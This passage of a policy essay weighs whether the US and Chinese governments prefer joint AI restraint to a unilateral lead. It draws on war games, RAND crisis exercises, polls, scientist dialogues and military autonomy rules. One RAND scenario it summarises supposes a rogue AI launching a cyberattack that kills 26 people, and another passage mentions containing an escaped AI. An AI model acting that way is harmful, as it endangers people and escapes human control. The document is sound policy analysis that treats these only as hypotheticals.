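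If neither government is paying for verification, that is slight evidence that neither strongly prefers joint restraint. The most likely explanation would be that neither expects to soon sign an agreement that needs verification.

There is no clear public case of either government giving up an AI capability it wanted on condition that the other did the same. The promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches and major military operations come closest, but they may have ruled out only things neither side wanted to do. The two governments do make conditional bargains on other subjects. China suspended its ban on selling critical minerals to the United States during the trade truce and can restore the ban if the truce fails. Each side can see within weeks whether the minerals are arriving, which makes that bargain much easier to enforce than a limit on AI training.

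In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a less demanding approach, "AI safety in parallel," in which each country acts at home. This could make both countries' models safer without a treaty or inspections. But neither government would have to make its restraint depend on the other's, so even if the plan succeeded, it would reveal little about whether they prefer joint restraint to a lead.

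## What simulations, surveys and unofficial dialogues add

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet had to choose in public between stopping AI development alongside its rival and continuing alone. People without the power to order a halt have faced versions of that choice in role-playing games, opinion polls and meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their choices, and what changed their minds, give some idea of what might sway the two countries' leaders.

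### Players who agree to slow down and then cheat

"Intelligence Rising" is a role-playing game about the race for advanced AI. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and what AI research to do, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

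Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the dangers of AI. The players were therefore probably more worried about AI than the leaders they portrayed.

Even so, they rarely held back for long. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of AI resources would not. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some groups paused before AI had reached that level, and their games often ended better.

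The broken agreements are weaker evidence that teams wanted to win than they seem. If each of the four teams were 80% likely to comply, the chance that all four would is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so most agreements would fail even though every team usually kept its word. Teams also had to answer without knowing what the others had said, so a team might have cheated because it feared the others would. A facilitator could separate that fear from a wish for the lead by telling a team, before it answered, that all the others had complied, since a team that still cheated would want the lead.

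The rules also encouraged cheating. Each team had its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The designers therefore partly determined the preferences that players seemed to reveal, much as modelers do when they choose the value of winning in a formal model.

Several things affected whether restraint lasted. The facilitator made cheating harder when the teams had put more effort into verification. Governments that left negotiation until the end of the game usually ran out of time. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams could no longer rely on earlier agreements. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader, as Katzke and Futerman would predict. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires a prior promise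 that each country will keep its own form of government, whichever wins the race. In the payoff tables, such a promise raises the value of exploited restraint (S), because the loser survives.

Teams playing the Chinese government were generally more consistent about safety than teams playing the American one. This is poor evidence about the real Chinese government, because none of the 43 games was held in China (21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and eight online), and many players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones. The findings also depend heavily on the memories of three people who designed the game and had filled in a written record for only 17 of the sessions.

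### American officials in an imaginary crisis

The players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much closer to power, but only to power in Washington. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people respond to an AI crisis, typically playing the senior officials on the National Security Council who advise the president. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the project's first year or so, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

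*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario that bears most directly on restraint. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company that claims to have already reached AGI asks the government for direct support.

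Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. Players who thought that getting AGI first would bring an advantage also wanted a more aggressive response. The danger of racing and the value of winning also decide the ranking in most of the formal models, and the fact that players argued over them without using equations gives those models some support.

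But the scenario opens with China racing, so a player who wanted to speed up may have been choosing a mutual race (P) over exploited restraint (S), and might have advised the president to stop if China had stopped. Six groups of invited players are also too few to show which side would prevail in a real cabinet.

A second scenario shows that the same people might quickly turn from confrontation to cooperation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. The players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act forcefully to deter further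 moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, Washington should cooperate with Beijing at once to lock down networks before it spread. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. In such a crisis, a prompt and believable message from Beijing through that channel might decide which advice the president followed. But helping China contain an AI that has already escaped doesn't require either country to stop training new ones. Even a government that wanted the lead would cooperate, to keep its own power stations working.

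*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in RAND's series, also focuses on American preparedness and proposes better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how advanced AI spreads. The players in all these exercises advise a fictional president who is willing to listen. But the actual president spent much of September 2026 calling the warnings exaggerated, so officials who feared a loss of control might have found him harder to persuade than the other players in a RAND exercise.

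### Slower, but still ahead of China

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but most also want the United States to develop it faster than China does. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was moving too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults by CBS News and the pollster YouGov, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the country had to develop it faster than China to be competitive.

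These two wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is big enough to survive a slowdown. A voter who holds both might welcome a joint halt that kept the present gap, or might reject any agreement that let China catch up.

Survey answers depend heavily on the options a question offers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. As the article describes it, the question didn't mention that careful development might lose the country its lead, so that option was easy to favour. When the polling firm Change Research did mention this risk in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind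 China)* (2026)). People who would accept that risk would presumably also accept a halt that China joined, which is less risky.

In the Associated Press poll, people rated each goal separately instead of choosing between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Since these figures add up to well over 100%, roughly a quarter of Americans or more must have rated both goals highly, but the poll can't show which one they would give up.

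An older question comes closer to comparing joint restraint (R) with a unilateral lead (T). In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, polled 1,040 Americans. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and strict testing that would prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China (TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). The other 27% presumably chose neither or weren't sure. This suggests that more Americans had stag hunt preferences than prisoner's dilemma preferences. But the first option had the United States imposing restraint on everyone else, which is more flattering to Americans than a treaty between equals. The institute also didn't ask what the United States should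 do if China had already agreed to stop.

All five polls sampled American adults or voters, so they don't measure the views of officials or generals, or opinion in China. The respondents also didn't have to give anything up. Trump has said that he won't accept rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value, and some respondents who said they wanted to slow AI development might agree with him if their own pensions lost value.

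Public opinion didn't seem to constrain him much either. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, but his own party was less worried. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three quarters of Democrats. He began talking about "moderate regulations" only after the midterm elections, which suggests he wasn't mainly trying to win votes.

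### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. They have met in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (both 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025), and published a statement each time. According to IDAIS, the Beijing group recommended red lines for AI development, and the Shanghai group discussed misalignment and urged governments to cooperate. Such red lines would be a form of joint restraint if governments enforced them, so scientists from both sides have endorsed in principle something that neither government has offered the other.

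The signatories include Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the last two. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens the Venice meeting to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal to scientists of East and West, which warned of nuclear war.

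Some of the Chinese participants are close to their government. MIRI lists Yao, Zeng Yi and the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment traces the institute's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, so researchers' ideas can gain some official standing in China. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the best-known Western participants, work at Canadian universities and have no comparable position in Washington. But Yao's role at CnAISDA doesn't give him the authority to stop a Chinese company from training a model.

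IDAIS is one of many unofficial channels, which diplomats call Track II. ChinaTalk cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Their participants and purposes vary a lot:

- Former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing in October 2025 and agreed on a common text about the digital economy, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).
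- Senator Bernie Sanders held a meeting with Chinese and American scholars at which one speaker proposed "safe zones" for joint work on safety technology and risk monitoring, according to Tsinghua University.
- At talks on military AI, the two sides acted out a case in which one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because an algorithm has gone wrong. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the aim was to show that broad principles wouldn't help either military in a real incident.

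The last of these is unusual because Chinese and American participants worked through a crisis together. It tested whether one side could believe that the other hadn't meant to attack, which matters for avoiding a war, but neither side was asked to give up a weapon.

A government that wanted the lead would have little reason to forbid unofficial dialogues, since they commit it to nothing and its own experts come home knowing more about the other side. Participants usually already believe that AI is dangerous or that the two countries should cooperate, yet even they have trouble understanding one another. A participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was struck by how differently the two sides understand the term "AI safety." The two countries could issue a shared statement without resolving that difference, but they would have to resolve it to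 write a treaty defining which models are too dangerous to train.

### Worried people who race anyway

The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements and the RAND players who favoured an entente seem to have been motivated by the danger of AI. If that were their only reason, persuading leaders of the danger might be enough to make them prefer joint restraint.

"Intelligence Rising" suggests that leaders who came to share Hinton's view of the danger might still keep racing, either because they wanted the benefits of winning or because they couldn't trust their rivals. Many of its players came from the same circles as people who sign warnings about AI, but their own fears didn't stop them once they had a company or a country to win for. Those who played companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end to avoid losing.

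The game may exaggerate this, since no real lives are at stake. A president might be much more careful, but he would also have to answer to generals, investors and voters, whom the players could mostly ignore.

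## How preferences differ from one issue to another

A president who would never halt frontier training might still refuse to let software launch a nuclear missile. What a government loses by holding back, what it gains by carrying on alone and the chance of getting caught all vary from one use of AI to the next. A government can therefore be in a stag hunt on one issue and a prisoner's dilemma on another. Military policy is a good place to look for such differences because both governments have published statements on what they will let machines do.

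### People in nuclear launch decisions

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" was one administration's policy, and a later administration could drop it. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress added a statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The statement sets policy but creates no penalty.

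The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban.

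None of these American rules depends on what China does, which is good evidence that Washington would keep people in charge of launches even if Beijing didn't, at least while Washington thinks US forces can survive a first strike. China has published much less about its command system. Its 2024 pledge and the Party's insistence on controlling the missiles suggest that it would also keep people in charge, but its smaller arsenal gives it more reason to worry about responding too slowly.

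### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. Its main rule, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt, as are some defences against missiles that arrive too fast for people to react.

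The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive makes it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons, as long as the Pentagon follows existing law and its own procedures. That seems a fair description of what the Pentagon intended.

The policy may become looser. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to be public yet. The armed forces had also revised their targeting doctrine in April. According to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to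 adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The weapon would also have to keep records of how it selected targets, which might someday be useful to inspectors. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two thirds the office that would test these weapons.

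On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build up drones and robots across the armed forces. The United States has only 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test new systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander, and the command until 1 October to reach initial capability. A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his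 existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command's creation shows that Washington expects a lot from drones, but not that it wants to remove people from decisions to kill, since many of the drones will probably have human pilots. The command will also have career paths and a general to defend them, which will make it harder for Washington to accept restraint later.

### What Washington deleted in Geneva

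The April doctrine gives a defensive reason for autonomy, which is that adversaries may adopt it too. Washington's behaviour at the UN talks in Geneva suggests this is not its only reason, because if it were, Washington should welcome rules that bound everyone. In September, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours getting provisions removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays the Washington Post, reports that one of these provisions required a person to verify the targets an AI system identifies before an attack. Two months later, by Bessent's account, Trump agreed with Xi that people should always be involved in military decisions. The administration accepts human control as a general principle but resists rules that would require it for particular targets.

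Russia did more than the United States to block rules at the November conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority dropped the word "negotiate" and then the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" to win Russia's consent. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for such rules, but *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) describes the same outcome. Because Russia took part, these talks can't show whether the United States would accept the same rule in a deal with China alone.

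### China's line between using and developing

At the same UN forum in April 2018, China backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its 2022 paper, which defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, said acceptable ones could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they stayed under human control and a person could suspend them at any time. Governments would regulate these acceptable weapons but continue to build them.

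A ban on use can be meaningful even if it allows development. In 1995 countries agreed by consensus to a protocol banning blinding lasers, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop them. It also lets armies use lasers against sensors and gunsights, which was the main use they wanted lasers for. China later suggested the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons.

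A ban on use raises the payoff for exploited restraint (S). A country that still has the weapons can reply in kind if its rival breaks the ban, so it risks less by complying. But each side must believe that the other will not use its finished weapons, which is hard to check with autonomous drones. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but that, by design and standard procedure, waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. An army could change that procedure overnight, and its drones would look the same from outside.

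China's position would suit a government that feared being the only one without such weapons, but it would also suit one that wanted a stockpile ready to use. Either government would give up little by adopting it.

### Biology, break-ins, control and training

No government gains from a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a dangerous pathogen, since an epidemic can spread to its own people. The United States and China therefore each have a reason to prevent this whatever the other does. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risk that people will use AI to learn about biological and similar weapons. But prevention requires a bigger sacrifice from China, because many of its companies let people download their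 models, and anyone who does can strip out the safeguards. A state that used an unreleased model in a secret biological weapons programme would pose a different problem, much closer to the one the Soviet programme posed in the 1970s.

Cyber incidents also combine two issues. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Each government would like to hear about the other's accidents, but neither has offered to give up attacks, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy doesn't apply to cyber capabilities. A government could therefore maintain a channel for reporting incidents and later use it to pass off an attack as an accident.

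Loss of control requires separate rankings for the outcome itself and for what each government would give up to avoid it. Both governments want to keep control of AI and would fund better tests. Whether either would accept slower progress is the same question that arises with frontier training, where the most money is at stake.

### Six issues compared

The brackets in the tables show the confidence in each judgement. High means a government's published policy or visible conduct, or the technology itself, directly supports the judgement. Medium means the evidence is indirect, and low means the judgement is mostly inference.

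| Issue | Cost of holding back | Gain from carrying on alone | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Very low for the US, higher for China's smaller force (medium) | Surer retaliation, at the risk of accidental war (medium) | Almost never (high) |
| Autonomous weapons | High, since people are slow and radio links fail (high) | Large in battle until the rival follows (medium) | Seldom (high) |
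| Help with biological weapons | Low for closed models, higher for downloadable ones (medium) | Almost none from helping terrorists (high) | Yes in public models, no in secret ones (high) |
| Cyber incidents caused by AI agents | Some embarrassment and lost secrecy (medium) | Small from hiding accidents, larger from disguising attacks (low) | The break-in often, the intent seldom (medium) |
| Loss of control | Low for testing, high for slowing down (medium) | Speed, with a danger to itself (low) | Seldom before something goes wrong (medium) |
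| Frontier training | Very high (high) | Possibly decisive (low) | Large data centres yes, what they train no (medium) |

| Issue | United States: likely ranking and best evidence | China: likely ranking and best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Restraint whatever China does, because its policy sets no conditions (high) | Restraint, perhaps whatever the US does, given the 2024 pledge and Party control (medium) |
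| Autonomous weapons | A race over strict limits, given its deletions in Geneva (medium) | Unclear, since it would ban use but not development (low) |
| Help with biological weapons | Restraint whatever China does, given Trump's 2025 promise and its testing of models (medium) | The same, given its safety framework, though its companies release downloadable models (low) |
| Cyber incidents caused by AI agents | Mutual alerts over silence, because it proposed the channel (medium) | The same, because it accepted the channel (low) |
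| Loss of control | Wants control but won't slow down much for it, given Trump's reply to Amodei (medium) | Wants control at an unknown price, given Xi's speeches and the *Qiushi* article (low) |
| Frontier training | A unilateral lead over joint restraint, and perhaps deadlock, given Trump's September remarks (medium) | Unknown, since it has neither made nor received an offer to stop (low) |

The Chinese column is less certain throughout, because Beijing publishes less and has less often had to answer a specific proposal.

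### Agreement where a lead is worth little

The two governments have agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions, a channel for incidents and, loosely, a human role in major military operations. They have not agreed to limit drones or AI training. This suggests that they may agree only where a unilateral lead has little value. Bessent nearly endorsed this explanation when he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

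There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a rival would detect a breach with probability *d*, and the breach would then cost the cheater *k*. A government that expects its rival to comply will keep its own word only if

$$T - R \le dk.$$

For nuclear launches, T is probably below R for both countries, so the promise holds even though nobody can check it. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, T − R is 1, so a penalty of about 1.1 is enough to deter cheating if the rival has a 90% chance of noticing, but the penalty has to be 20 if the chance is 5%. The United States and China do not inspect each other's AI, so *d*, the chance of noticing, is small on most issues, and only promises that need no enforcement can last.

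However, the hypothesis is circular if the only evidence that a lead is worth little is that the two governments agreed to forgo it. It needs separate evidence of the lead's value, such as what each government was spending on the capability before the agreement. By that measure, Washington values autonomous weapons highly, since it requested about $55 billion for them for 2027. There is no public sign that either country was spending anything on automated launch.

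Vagueness could explain the pattern just as well. All three agreements are vague or impossible to check, and a government can sign a vague text on a valuable capability too. The loose version of the November understanding covers weapons that both armies badly want, and it was possible only because it requires so little of them. A lead in AI help with biological weapons is worth almost nothing, yet the two governments have announced no specific agreement about such help. That doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which is only about where agreement can occur, but it shows that a worthless lead isn't enough to produce an agreement. Beijing may be protecting its downloadable models, or officials may not have got round to the issue.

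The hypothesis is false as a general rule about rivals. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because chemical weapons, which armies valued more, would be harder to ban. The biological ban followed in 1972, while the chemical ban, which included inspections, came only in 1993. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, though each had valued them enough to deploy hundreds. They scrapped nearly 2,700 and let each other's inspectors watch. A high *d* made up for a high T − R, although Mikhail Gorbachev had probably also come to value the missiles less than his predecessors did.

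An agreement between the two governments to limit frontier training would refute the hypothesis for AI if it stopped models both were already paying to build, because they would be giving up a lead that both plainly valued. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike would be nearly as good a counterexample, and diplomats have already drafted something like it. A training cap far above anything either country planned to build would not refute the hypothesis. The value each government places on the lead has to be measured before the talks, because defenders of the hypothesis could otherwise argue that leaders who sign a real limit must have stopped valuing the lead.

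### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Experts on the current talks disagree about whether easy agreements can lead to further ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

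Yoder and Haynes's model implies that the nuclear pledge reveals little about a government's preferences on frontier training. Suppose that keeping people in charge of nuclear launches matters a hundredth as much as a limit on frontier training. A government that wanted the lead would still make the pledge to gain an advantage in frontier training, as long as it thought there was at least a 0.5% chance that its rival preferred joint restraint.

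Small agreements can still help in ways the model leaves out. Officials who have run an incident channel for a few years will know whom to call and what the other side means by a "serious" failure. That knowledge makes it easier to carry out a bargain both sides already want, but it doesn't make a government want one.

The history of nuclear testing supports both camps. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. Treaties on outer space, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence followed within nine years. But the superpowers moved testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. Public alarm about fallout had pushed them towards the treaty, and that alarm faded as the fallout declined. Countries didn't finish negotiating a complete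 ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

The same could happen with AI. The Straits Times reports that Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. A president who can claim to have dealt with the danger has less reason to attempt anything harder. So far the agreements have become broader but less exact, from one shared sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024 to an unwritten understanding about military AI in 2026. If the small steps were building trust, each should require both sides to give up more than the last, and that hasn't happened yet. Two years is a short time, though, and the 1963 treaty hadn't led to a more demanding agreement after two years either.
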